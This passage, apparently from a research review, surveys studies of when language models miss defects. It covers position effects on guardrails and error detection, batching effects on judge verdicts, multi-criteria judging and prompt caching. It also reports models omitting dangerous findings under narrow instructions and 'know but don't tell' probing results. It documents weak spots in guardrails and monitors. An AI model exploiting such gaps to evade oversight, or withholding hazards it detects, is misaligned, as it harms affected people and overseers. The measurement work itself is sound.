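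Training data seems to matter too. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to look up an item in a short list. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured the start. The U-shape appeared only when the training answers came from the first and last places. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to begin with the first items, and models that had to recall the last few did best on the most recent. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together developed the U-shape, while a Llama model with a billion parameters recalled nearly everything, regardless of position. Salvatore and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining requires both kinds of recall. Both studies used small models and artificial tasks, so they show that training can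 produce the U-shape, but not that it did so in commercial models.

Further training can also remove much of the dip. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) retrained six models and raised both average and worst-position accuracy in all 12 comparisons. Accuracy at middle positions rose by up to 18 points in one model, and three curves became statistically indistinguishable from flat. These results show that the architecture doesn't make the dip inevitable, though they don't prove that training caused it. The same experiments are evidence against distance as the sole cause, because changing the position encoding so that the documents appeared closer together deepened the dip in a model that had not been retrained.

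Attention is at least part of the mechanism. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) increased the attention that Qwen3 models gave to the middle passages, which flattened or inverted the curve, depending on the strength of the change. Applying the same change to every passage did not improve performance in the middle and could make the dip slightly worse.

In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) used probes to show that models encoded the location of the target information even when their answers were wrong. This "know but don't tell" pattern resembles noticing a problem without reporting it, and it suggests that some failures to use information in the middle of an input happen after the model has located it. But the models were asked about the target information, so the result doesn't show that they also register problems nobody asked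 about.

### Does the curve hold for defects?

The most controlled evidence comes from *LongGuard*, where Chen and colleagues placed the unsafe text at the start or end of the filler, or a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. At every length, the average catch rate for unsafe prompts was higher at the two ends than at the three middle positions. The gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at about 16,000. Dilution can't explain the difference between positions, because at a given length the unsafe text makes up the same share of the input wherever it is.

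The pattern was different for unsafe replies, which guardrails caught most often when the unsafe content was at the start. At long lengths, they caught it no more often at the end than in the middle. Guardrails also differed greatly from one another. At 8,000 to 16,000 words, three had gaps of 38 to 44 points between the ends and the middle, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and PolyGuard-7B were affected fairly little by position. WildGuard and ShieldGemma caught almost nothing at any position. These figures are catch rates only, so a shift in threshold could explain some of the gap.

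Finding errors in a document is a more open-ended task than applying a guardrail's definition of harmful content. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 973 Chinese financial documents planted with 15 types of error. The errors ranged from impossible dates to figures that contradict a table elsewhere in the document. They divided the documents into thirds and found that errors in the middle were the hardest to detect. Qwen3-14B, the strongest model in this comparison, scored 22.7% on errors in the first third, 13.1% in the middle and 20.6% in the last. Six of the nine model configurations scored lowest in the middle. GPT-4o-mini scored zero in both the first and middle thirds, and the other two did worst in the first.

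The evidence for a U-shape here is weaker than that count suggests. The average scores across the nine configurations are 7.1% for the beginning, 6.5% for the middle and 10.4% for the end. The advantage for the end is clearer, since seven of the nine configurations scored highest there. Several scores are so close to zero that their order means little. The comparison also leaves out GPT-4o, the best performer on the benchmark as a whole, and the largest open model it includes has only 14 billion parameters.

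The paper doesn't say what the positional scores measure. They are probably not catch rates for the full benchmark, because Qwen3-14B caught 37.5% of all errors, more than its score in any third. The paper also doesn't report a false alarm rate for each third. The researchers did not test the same error in different positions, so the scores may differ because the middle of a prospectus contains harder material than its opening pages.

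Splitting a document into pieces leaves no error far from the start or end of an input. He and colleagues tried this remedy with five Qwen-based configurations. The average catch rate rose from 28% to 38%, but precision fell from 37% to 15%. The overall result was worse because of false alarms, since the total number of errors caught went up. He and colleagues instead attribute it to separate pieces hiding contradictions between distant passages, which must happen for some errors.

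*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) used a more controlled design, moving the rows with relevant errors while keeping the question, the table's contents and the correct answer the same. A GPT model found 43.9% of the errors near the start of the table and 60.6% of those near the end. The rate rose from 47.8% to 59.4% for a MiniMax model and from 61.1% to 72.8% for a Qwen model. These results don't fit a symmetrical U, in which the rates at both ends would be equal. The increase from start to end was smaller for all three models when they could inspect the table with code, which suggests that a systematic search reduces the effect of position. Presenting the same table in a wide format instead of a compact one lowered the discovery rate by 8 to 16 percentage points.

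A defect's position can affect whether models notice it, but the middle is not always the worst place. In short inputs, position may have no effect. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions and found no consistent link between an instruction's place in the list and whether the models followed it. Position could matter for different reasons in an agent transcript, a short plan or a batch, because the model must also judge the surrounding steps or items.

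### Moving the task, and what remains in newer models

Reviewers also need to keep track of what they have been asked to do. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the position of the task itself, putting a school mathematics problem either at the end of an input or in the middle, surrounded by 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of filler. The filler was neutral prose, other problems with worked solutions, or other problems without answers.

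The effect of position depended heavily on the type of filler. With 64,000 tokens of worked solutions as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle. With neutral prose of the same length, it solved 98% at the end and 100% in the middle. In neutral prose, position had almost no effect on three of the five older models at any length, although the small Qwen 2.5-7B lost about 30 points at the longer lengths.

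Across the five older models, when the target problem was in the middle of the input, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. At the end, 22% did, and most of those matches were probably coincidence. The models often seem to have answered the wrong problem instead of failing to solve the right one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions could account for some of what they call a position effect.

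In 8,000-token inputs, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their usual accuracy with the problem at the end. Putting two copies in the middle was less reliable, raising one Kimi model from 40% to 92% but leaving Qwen 2.5-7B at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end fully or almost fully restored accuracy in two of the four models tested, while the other two remained 10 to 12 points short. The copy at the end both repeats the task and makes it more recent, so the test can't separate those effects.

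The newer models did much better among worked solutions, but not among unanswered problems. These are their results at 64,000 tokens.

| Model | Worked solutions, end → middle | Unanswered problems, end → middle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 82% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 50% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 64% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 84% → 30% |

Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful, but most of the drops among unanswered problems are too large to be chance. For three of the four models, results barely change with position in one setting and change sharply in another, so testing position in only one setting could suggest either that it matters or that it doesn't. A log full of pending refund requests resembles the unanswered problems more than it resembles neutral prose, though a monitor that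 has to review every request doesn't face the same confusion about which one to answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their results don't establish how the strongest current models behave. Developers' headline results wouldn't reveal the problem either. The main result tables for the four newer models all included coding and agent benchmarks, but none included any of the seven families of long-context tests that the researchers looked for. Even if a model scored equally well on those long-context tests wherever the fact appeared, it might still miss defects in some positions, because finding a requested fact is easier than noticing a defect. A direct test would apply the paired design, with graded scores, at each position in a long input.

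Whoever sets up a review can easily control where the instructions go, for example by repeating them after the document, but can't control where a defect sits without knowing its location.

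## Judging many items in one prompt

A model given a batch, such as the shop's 25 refunds, has to judge every item, whereas in most of the experiments so far it did not have to judge the text around the item.

People batch items to save money, because providers charge for every token a model reads and a separate call for each item repeats the instructions. Matter, Schirmer and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the increase of violent speech in Incel communities*, used GPT-4 to label 45,611 forum posts. Their instructions took about 500 tokens and an average post about 50, so instructions would have made up about 91% of the input in a call with one post. At the price they give, the input would have cost about $250 one post at a time and about $27 in batches of 50.

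The saving relies on an assumption that the verdict on an item depends only on that item. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, call a grader with this property separable. Its verdict stays the same wherever the item sits in the prompt, whichever items share the prompt, and whatever order they come in. Nothing in an ordinary language model guarantees this, because the model writes its verdicts one after another and computes each from everything before it. The probability of a list of verdicts y, given the texts x, is

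p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y₂₅ | x, y₁, …, y₂₄)

where x contains all 25 texts. When the model writes the twelfth verdict, it has already read the other 24 items and written eleven verdicts, and any of these could affect the twelfth.

### One student answer in four prompts

Xie and Alanwar tested separability on three tasks: rating the harm in social-media comments, grading students' short science answers against a reference answer, and guessing a review's star rating from its text. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 items per task, first one at a time and then in batches of 25. The researchers randomly divided the items into batches three times and converted each rating into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a student's answer counts as correct.

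One student wrote that an organism's optimum condition is in its range of tolerance, which matches the reference answer. Qwen3-4B graded this answer correct with a probability of 0.97 when it was the only one in the prompt. In one random batch, the model graded the same answer only partially correct, with a probability of about 1.00. It graded the answer partially correct in a second batch (0.85) and correct in a third (1.00). Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction made no difference within the first batch. The model's confidence did not indicate that its verdict depended on the batch.

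This example is an illustration, but such changes were common. When the items were randomly divided into batches a second time, 11% to 22% of decisions on harm and grading changed, depending on the model and task. Almost any edit to a prompt changes some decisions, so Xie and Alanwar also measured the effect of two trivial edits, renaming the labels and rewording the instruction. The more disruptive of the two changed 4% to 8% of decisions. On star ratings, an easy task for the models, a new division changed only 3% to 4%.

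Larger models were somewhat steadier, but not reliably so. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on harm and grading. However, Qwen3-32B's batched decisions on harm differed from its standalone ones for 17% of comments, compared with 14% for Qwen3-8B. The study did not test the leading commercial models. An earlier study of Chinese comments by the same researchers found that a closed moderation model changed 9% to 11% of its decisions in batches of 16, but under 2% when it judged the same batches twice.

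Dilution does not explain these results well, because making the batches ten times larger changed only slightly more decisions. Grading items in batches of five changed 9% to 16% of decisions relative to grading each item alone, and batches of 50 changed 12% to 23%.

### Order, slot and neighbours

Each item in a batch has a slot, a set of neighbours that share the prompt, and an order in which those neighbours appear. Xie and Alanwar separated the effects of these three factors by changing some and keeping the others fixed. Their results for Qwen3-8B on harm follow.

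| What changed for the item | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Order of its neighbours | 9.3% |
| Order and slot | 12.8% |
| Order and neighbours | 13.0% |
| Order, slot and neighbours | 14.9% |

Changing the neighbours as well as the order and slot raises the figure from 12.8% to 14.9%, so the choice of neighbours accounts for about 2 points. By the same subtraction, the slot also accounts for about 2 points. The order of the neighbours accounts for about 9, and the remaining point or two comes from combinations, such as a neighbour that matters only when the item is in a certain slot. This split is approximate because the estimate for order comes from only five of the 25 slots. Across all models on harm and grading, order accounted for 62% to 80% of the changed decisions.

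Reordering an item's neighbours changed only 4% of decisions when the item was in the first slot, compared with 10% to 12% in the other slots tested. This makes sense because the model reads the first item first and writes its verdict first.

An item's neighbours in a batch can influence its verdict through their texts or through the verdicts the model has already given them. To separate the two, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item, edited the preceding text, and recorded the verdict it then chose. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from a batch where the item had different neighbours changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%, and replacing both changed 9% to 22%.

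Making both replacements together changes less than the sum of the two separate changes, and often less than either alone. Part of the effect of a single replacement probably comes from the mismatch between texts and verdicts, since the model was less certain when texts were paired with another batch's verdicts. But the content of the verdicts also matters. Lowering every earlier verdict by one level changed between 8% and 54% of decisions, while inserting the verdicts the model gives the same neighbours when it judges them alone changed only 2% to 12%.

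### How accuracy can stay stable while decisions change

People usually check a batched system by comparing its accuracy with that of standalone judgement on a labelled sample. On harm and grading, this check would have given little cause for concern, since batching changed the AUC of the five smaller models by between −0.033 and +0.010.

Accuracy can stay the same because two sets of verdicts can contain equally many errors on different items. For yes-or-no decisions, the share that changes between two runs, A and B, is

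flip rate = error rate of A + error rate of B − 2 × share of items wrong in both

If two runs each get 200 of 1,000 items wrong, and 120 of those items are the same, both runs have 80% accuracy but differ on 160 decisions. The models in *Judged in Company* had error rates of 20% to 38% on harm and grading, high enough that many decisions could change while accuracy stayed the same.

A second reason is that small movements in a model's scores can produce many flips. Suppose that the batch moves each item's score up or down by a typical amount s, while the threshold for a yes stays fixed. Most of the flips come from items within about s of the threshold, and the number of such items is roughly proportional to s. The variance that the batch adds is s², so flips grow with the square root of that variance. If the scores follow a bell curve with the threshold in the middle, and the batch contributes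 a share D of the total variance, the flip rate is

arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π

When the share D is 1%, 4.5% of decisions flip, and when it is 10%, 14.4% flip. The loss of AUC is proportional to D, so it can still be small when flips are already common. On harm and grading, Xie and Alanwar estimate D at 6% to 24%. Their model makes strong assumptions, but it predicted several patterns in the data that they had not fitted it to, with average errors below one percentage point.

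The strongest evidence in favour of batching comes from Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. They had eight commercial models classify tweets about content moderation in batches of up to 1,000, and compared the results with trained coders' labels. Six of the eight lost less than 2 points of accuracy in batches of 100, while token costs fell by over 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any batch size. In batches of 250 or more, two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points, and many of their outputs could not be read as labels.

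Several models sorted tweets by topic more accurately as the batches grew, possibly because they could use the other tweets to work out the boundaries between categories.

These results are compatible with *Judged in Company*. Pipal and colleagues ran each condition once, with the tweets in one fixed order, so they could not see whether a different batch would have changed the decisions. They recommend batches of 25 to 100. Stable accuracy may be all that matters to a researcher who wants to know what share of tweets discuss a topic, but it is less reassuring to a customer whose refund is rejected because of the other refunds in the prompt.

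*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) found the same contrast in models that score several search results in one prompt. Five trained scorers ranked passages almost equally well. But when the researchers reordered the passages, the sets that scored above a threshold before and after overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84.

### When a batch shifts the threshold

Some of the changed decisions come from a general shift in how readily the model flags items. Gemma-4, one of the five smaller models in *Judged in Company*, flagged 49% of comments as harmful when judging them one at a time and 31% in batches. Its AUC rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835, so it still ranked the comments as well as before. For Gemma-4 and one other model on the harm task, resetting the threshold so that the model flagged the same share of comments as it had one at a time removed about half of the disagreement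 with the standalone verdicts. In the other cases it removed less, because most of the changes were specific to particular items.

Matter and colleagues had seen a similar drop with GPT-4. As they raised the batch size from 10 to 200 posts, the share labelled explicitly violent fell from 28% to 16%. The share labelled implicitly violent, the subtler category, fell proportionally more, from 14% to 2%. These are shares of all posts, so they don't show how many of the violent posts GPT-4 caught. Smaller batches did not always agree better with the human labels. Agreement with one annotator was highest in batches of 20, and with the other in batches of 100. The researchers chose 50 because its mix of labels came closest to the human average. Even the estimate of how violent the forum is overall therefore varied with the batch size.

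Models also refuse harmful requests less reliably when the requests arrive in a batch with harmless ones, according to work that Xie and Alanwar cite.

Batching can also make a model flag more items. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models decide from titles and abstracts which studies belonged in a literature review, either one at a time or in batches of 20. In four reviews where 3% to 17% of the studies were relevant, batching raised the share that Llama-3.3-70B included by 4 to 11 percentage points. In a fifth review, where 53% were relevant, batching lowered the share by 25 points. Perhaps the model expects a moderate mix of yes and no in each batch, as the researchers suggest, but only one of the reviews was balanced. Batching also made GPT-5-mini include fewer studies in the balanced review, but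 its effect had no consistent direction in the others.

Between 6% and 27% of Llama's decisions changed, and between 1% and 14% of GPT-5-mini's. Some of GPT-5-mini's changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Adding a sentence stating the share of relevant studies to the batched prompts changed up to 9% of GPT-5-mini's decisions and none of Llama's.

In one of the reviews, batching raised Llama's summary scores even though most of the decisions it changed were for the worse. The review had 2,048 candidate studies, of which 71 were relevant. Batching changed 114 decisions, 29 for the better and 85 for the worse, yet Llama's F2 score (which penalises missed studies more than false inclusions) rose from 0.37 to 0.46. Llama found 29 relevant studies that it had previously missed and lost 13 that it had found, so its catch rate rose by 23 points. It also added 72 irrelevant studies, but the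 review contained 1,977 irrelevant studies, so the false alarm rate rose by less than 4 points. J therefore increased by about 0.19.

Very large batches can cause a clearer drop in the catch rate. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) varied the batch size on 790 references from a medical review. According to Hida and colleagues' summary, GPT-5-mini's catch rate was stable up to about 150 to 200 references per prompt and then fell sharply.

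### Why voting leaves much of the effect

One remedy for order effects is to judge each batch in several orders and take the majority verdict on each item, as a method called BatchPrompt does. Xie and Alanwar tested this by randomly dividing the items into batches in two ways and having the five smaller models judge each division in up to nine orders. With a majority vote over three orders, 71% to 76% of the verdict flips between the two divisions remained. With five orders, 60% to 69% remained, and with nine, 52% to 60%. Nine orders also cost nine times as much as one, which uses up most of the saving from a batch of 25.

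Reordering a batch doesn't change which items are in it, so voting across reorderings can't remove the influence of neighbouring items. In this experiment, that influence accounted for 11% to 22% of the variance due to the batch. Xie and Alanwar estimate that 4.5% to 8.9% of decisions would still differ between the two divisions of the items into batches, even after an unlimited number of reorderings.

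The other obstacle is that the number of flips falls only with the square root of the variance. Averaging scores over nine orders cuts the variance due to order to a ninth, but cuts flips only to about a third. Majority voting does worse because it ignores how close each score was to the threshold. Even if the choice of neighbours had no effect, a majority vote over nine orders would still leave over 40% of the flips.

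Voting over entirely new batches removes the influence of particular neighbours, but the majority verdict of fifteen random batches still differed from the standalone verdict on 8% to 18% of decisions, compared with 11% to 20% for a single batch. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict, rather than the standalone verdict, matched the human label in more than half of these disagreements.

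Training can help when voting is not enough. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* penalised a model during training whenever an item's score changed with the order of the list. This made the model's decisions more stable without lowering the quality of its rankings. None of the prompt changes the paper tested solved the problem.

Users can measure how much a model's decisions depend on how items are batched, even without knowing the correct answers, by dividing the same items into random batches twice and counting the decisions that change. That count needs a baseline, such as the number of decisions that change when only the item labels are changed.

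### Many criteria for one item

Another kind of batching gives the model one item and several questions about it. A reviewer might ask in one prompt whether an agent followed the refund policy, used the right tool and answered in the customer's language. The model has to look for several kinds of evidence in the same text, but it has no neighbouring items to read.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, using research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and coding-agent transcripts averaging 49,400. Human annotators had recorded whether each output met each criterion. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. It equals (1 + J)/2, so a 20-point drop means J falls by 0.40. The table shows the change in points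 for three of the six judges, relative to judging one criterion per call.

| Judge | Coding: 2, 3, 4, 5 criteria | Reports: 2, 3, 4 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −20, −26, −31, −20 | −2, −3, −1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −9, −28, −26, −32 | −3, −7, −2 |
| GLM-5.1 | −5, −19, −23, −35 | 0, −5, −1 |

All six judges did worse with four or five criteria per coding transcript. Kimi K2.6 scored 84 on the full coding benchmark with one criterion per call, and a 31-point drop from that score would leave it at 53, close to the chance level of 50.

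The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the batching test used only a fifth of the benchmark, about 170 coding criteria. If the sample is representative, only about 30 of those were unmet, so a few verdicts could change the score noticeably. But the losses are too large and too consistent to be only noise. Peng and colleagues attribute them to having to make several decisions about one long transcript, where the evidence is spread across tool calls, edits and repairs. The coding transcripts were longer than the reports and also a different kind of text, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

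Pipal and colleagues separated the number of questions from the length of the prompt, though with short tweets. Asking for up to ten labels per tweet lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points for seven of the eight models. Asking for 25 lowered it by 1.6 to 6.1 points for those seven and by 15.5 points for the eighth, GPT-5-nano. When the researchers asked for only four labels but padded the prompt to the same length, accuracy was the same as without the padding, so the losses came from the extra questions rather than the extra tokens.

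Batching criteria can also make a judge more lenient. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared separate calls for each criterion with a single call for all of them, on answers to medical and scientific questions. With the single call, a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, was more likely to mark a criterion as met, so it recognised more of the met criteria but caught fewer of the unmet ones. The shift was largest for criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. GPT-OSS-20B's judgments changed much less.

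Batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings across both judges. The study doesn't report an AUC, so it's unclear whether the judges became worse at discriminating or shifted their thresholds. The correct answers also came from a majority vote of three stronger models, not from people. Still, batching made the verdicts less stable, as repeated calls agreed less often in seven of the eight settings.

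### Saving money without batching

Prompt caching offers much of the saving from batching while keeping each item in a separate call. The provider stores its processing of the text at the start of a prompt and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. Xie and Alanwar report that cached input costs at most a tenth of the normal price for Anthropic's models and recent OpenAI models.

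Suppose the shop's policy and instructions take 4,000 tokens and each refund takes 200. At a tenth of the price, each refund costs the following, measured in full-price tokens.

| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| One refund per call | 4,200 | 600 |
| 25 refunds per call | 360 | 216 |

Caching removes most of the cost of separate calls, although batches of 25 remain cheaper. Separate cached calls cost less than uncached batches of fewer than ten refunds. These figures exclude the cost of the model's output and the one-off cost of storing the shared text. Caching also requires the shared text to come before the refund and to meet a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. The 500-token instructions that Matter and colleagues used would be slightly too short for even the lowest minimum.

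The same method works for judging one item against many criteria, with the transcript as the shared text. With a 50,000-token transcript and five criteria of 100 tokens each, a single call takes 50,500 tokens and five separate calls take 250,500. If the last four calls read the transcript from the cache, the five together cost as much as 70,500 uncached tokens, about 40% more than the single call.

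## Noticing a problem while doing another task

A judge with five criteria knows what to look for, but an agent processing a return hasn't been asked to look for problems. In practice, a competing task usually comes with a lot of extra text. Researchers can separate the effect of the task from the effect of the text by giving a model the same input twice and changing only the instruction.

### A life-threatening finding next to a lung nodule

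*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tests whether models mention a dangerous finding when asked about something else, using 64 written radiology scenarios. Each scenario combines one of eight descriptions of a lung nodule with one of eight unrelated dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the lungs and heart). Four models received every scenario under each of three instructions. The open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings, the focused one for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the exclusive one for a report on the nodule only. Two models then judged whether each response mentioned the dangerous finding.

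All four models reported nearly every dangerous finding with the open instruction. With the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported 8% of them, GPT-4o mini 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 53%. No model reported any with the exclusive instruction.

Shin measures the difference item by item:

gap = R(open) − R(task)

R is 1 if the response reports the finding and 0 if it doesn't. The average covers only items with an R(open) of 1, where the model reported the finding when asked for all findings. If a model leaves out a finding even when asked for all of them, it may be unable to recognise it, so the same omission during the nodule work-up wouldn't show whether the task affected reporting.

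This rule can produce a gap even when the task has no effect. If a model reported findings at random 80% of the time under either instruction, it would miss 20% of the items it had reported under the open instruction when given the other one, a gap of 0.20. The bias is negligible for the radiology text because reporting under the open instruction was close to 100%.

Another reason the gaps for the two OpenAI models are probably too large is that the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so they would have missed a warning at the end of a long work-up. Shin repeated the focused condition three weeks later with judges who read whole responses, and these models reported 19% to 20% of the findings. The models completed the requested work-up in about nine cases out of ten.

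Shin tested whether more work on the nodule leads to more omissions, as it should if that work uses up some limited capacity. The test asked models one, two or three questions about the nodule in 24 scenarios. A single question cut reporting from 100% to almost zero, and further questions didn't reduce it further. With three questions, Claude Haiku's reporting recovered to 88%, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero. The average response grew from 189 characters to 1,046 as questions were added. Shin therefore attributes the omissions to how broad an answer the model gives, rather than to its workload.

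Shin modeled an image experiment on a study in which 83% of radiologists searching scans for nodules failed to report a gorilla in the image. Shin pasted a star or a faint disc onto 12 chest images, making 48 versions, and asked models either to count the ribs or to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial. When asked to count ribs, neither OpenAI model ever mentioned the object, while Claude Sonnet mentioned the star in 54% of cases and the disc in 70%. Two of the 12 images turned out not to be X-rays and two were duplicates, but removing them did not change the direction of any result.

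Unlike the experiment in the main text, this one included 11 images without an object as controls. No model reported an object in them while counting ribs. With the open instruction, GPT-4o wrongly reported one in 36% of them and Sonnet in 18%. Because Sonnet's false reports also disappeared when it counted, its J fell only from 0.73 to about 0.62, and its d′ hardly changed, from 2.1 to about 2.0. Counting seems to have made Sonnet less likely to report an object, but not much worse at telling whether one was there, although 11 control images allow only a rough estimate. GPT-4o's J fell from 0.50 to 0. Since it never mentioned an object while counting, its answers can't show whether it detected any.

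### Is the model only following instructions?

A model that leaves out the pneumothorax may just be doing what the user asked. The exclusive instruction ruled out all other findings, so a model that detected the pneumothorax and obeyed gives the same answer as one that never detected it. The 0% result shows that these models will follow such an instruction even when doing so could harm a patient, but it is not evidence of whether they noticed the pneumothorax.

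The focused instruction doesn't forbid mentioning other findings, and a radiologist who saw a tension pneumothorax while investigating a nodule would mention it. Models also differ too much for the wording alone to explain the omissions. Shin gave 24 scenarios to three stronger models. Under the two narrow instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported at most 9% of the findings and GPT-5 reported none. However, GPT-5 often used its whole output allowance on reasoning, which left only nine usable comparisons for the focused instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 reported 83% to 96%. It still reported 96% when Shin forbade any other finding and warned that mentioning one would count as a failure. Shin suggests that developers' training may differ in how much weight it gives to following instructions and to reporting dangers.

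Whether models report a hazard also depends on the hazard. In 36 driving scenarios, Shin asked the four original models for the status of the vehicle ahead. They reported 58% to 97% of other hazards, such as a child entering the road. When the instruction excluded everything but the vehicle, they still reported 8% to 33%.

Shin answers the objection by arguing that instructions cause this failure in people too. In the original gorilla experiment, people who were counting basketball passes missed a person in a gorilla suit because counting was their task. The comparison is only partly convincing. Experimenters can ask viewers afterwards whether they saw anything unusual, and many say no. A model asked the same question can reread the input, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it had detected the finding the first time. Probes of the model's activations might show this, but Shin didn't use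 any. The focused result is therefore solid evidence that the model failed to report the finding, but it doesn't show whether the model detected it.

Shin also tested a remedy that works in either case. GPT-4o mini wrote focused reports on 24 scenarios and mentioned none of the dangerous findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original description and an instruction to flag any critical omission, and it restored all 24 findings. On 24 matched scenarios with no dangerous finding, it raised three false alerts but invented no acute findings, for a J of about 0.88. Sonnet had already reported nearly every finding when given the open instruction directly, so that instruction may explain the improvement as much as the second model does.

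### Asking a reviewer to verify

Reviewing a scientific paper would seem to include looking for its errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and had two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review the papers. For example, a speed-up in the abstract contradicted the results, or the text reversed the direction of an effect shown in the tables. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when the request included a sentence asking them to verify the paper's claims.

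The added sentence also hinted at where many of the errors were, by telling the models to check numbers in the abstract against the tables and claims about figures against the images. Alharbi used the sentence only on papers with planted errors and counted only reports that matched them, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Some or all of the gain could come from a lower threshold for reporting problems.

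Even with the extra sentence, the models missed 78% of the errors, so the wording of the task can't be the main obstacle here. The ordinary reviews suggest that the main obstacle is comparing information from different parts of a paper. Pixtral found about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, which a reader can spot within one sentence. It found only 20% to 36% of the contradictions between numbers in different parts of a paper, and Qwen found 1% to 3%. Neither model found any reversed trends. These models are old, but OpenAI's o3 also missed most of the errors in the SPOT benchmark's papers, even though its only task was to look for errors.

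### Flawed questions, with and without a request to check

Flawed questions allow a comparison with very little surrounding text. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected faulty science questions from about 100 students and gave them to four models with three different requests. The table shows how often the models recognised the flaw.

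| Model | Answer the question | Answer it, or state what prevents an answer | Only judge whether it has a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10% | 28% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14% | 25% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 40% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 49% | 88% |

Giving the models permission to object only partly reduced the difference while they still had a question to answer. But every question in the test was faulty, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Asking models to check can produce many false alarms, as it did in Wagner's test of false premises.

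Ahn and colleagues also read 646 of GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had called flawed when asked directly. In about 35% of them, it went straight to the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered a sound part of the question and ignored the rest. For example, one question stated that quenching and tempering are the same process, then asked how enthalpy applies to metallurgy. GPT-4 explained enthalpy but did not address the false statement. The researchers attribute these failures to token-by-token generation, in which the model never makes a separate decision about whether to answer or object.

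In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested mathematics problems both with a premise removed and in their complete form, which provides the clean control that the science questions lack. On the harder of their two problem sets, five reasoning models asked for the missing information in 19% to 32% of cases when they saw only the problem, and in 44% to 53% when the prompt invited questions. Inviting questions also raised the rate of needless questions about complete problems from 2–4% to 4–8%.

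J therefore rose from between 0.15 and 0.28 to between 0.40 and 0.45. The same rates, averaged over the five models, imply that c fell from about 1.3 to 0.8 and d′ rose from about 1.2 to 1.5. The invitation made the models readier to speak up and seems to have improved their discrimination somewhat. The exact split between these two effects is uncertain because the researchers scored one condition with a judge model and the other by keyword.

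Models also point out contradictions and errors in reasoning more often when told to check for them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, inserted such flaws into 1,200 mathematics problems. Fifteen models pointed out 4% to 41% of the flaws unprompted and 54% to 78% when the prompt told them to check the premises. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most extreme case, going from 4.0% to 74.2%.

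Newer models do better on some tests but not on others. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,146 flawed questions that combine text and images, without asking them to check for flaws. On average, the models pointed out a flaw in 33% of cases. GPT-5.1 did so in 32%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 40%, and the open Qwen3-VL models in 53% to 60%. When GPT-5.1 did object, its diagnosis scored 1.79 out of 2, so its main weakness was that it rarely objected. The benchmark counts a silent correction as a miss, and it can't measure false alarms because it includes no questions without flaws.

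On *BrainBench* (2026) questions with an embedded false premise, GPT-4o mini scored 7%, while Claude Haiku and Opus models scored 100%. Some models can therefore avoid the weakness, at least when the flaw sits in a short question.

### Noticing without saying

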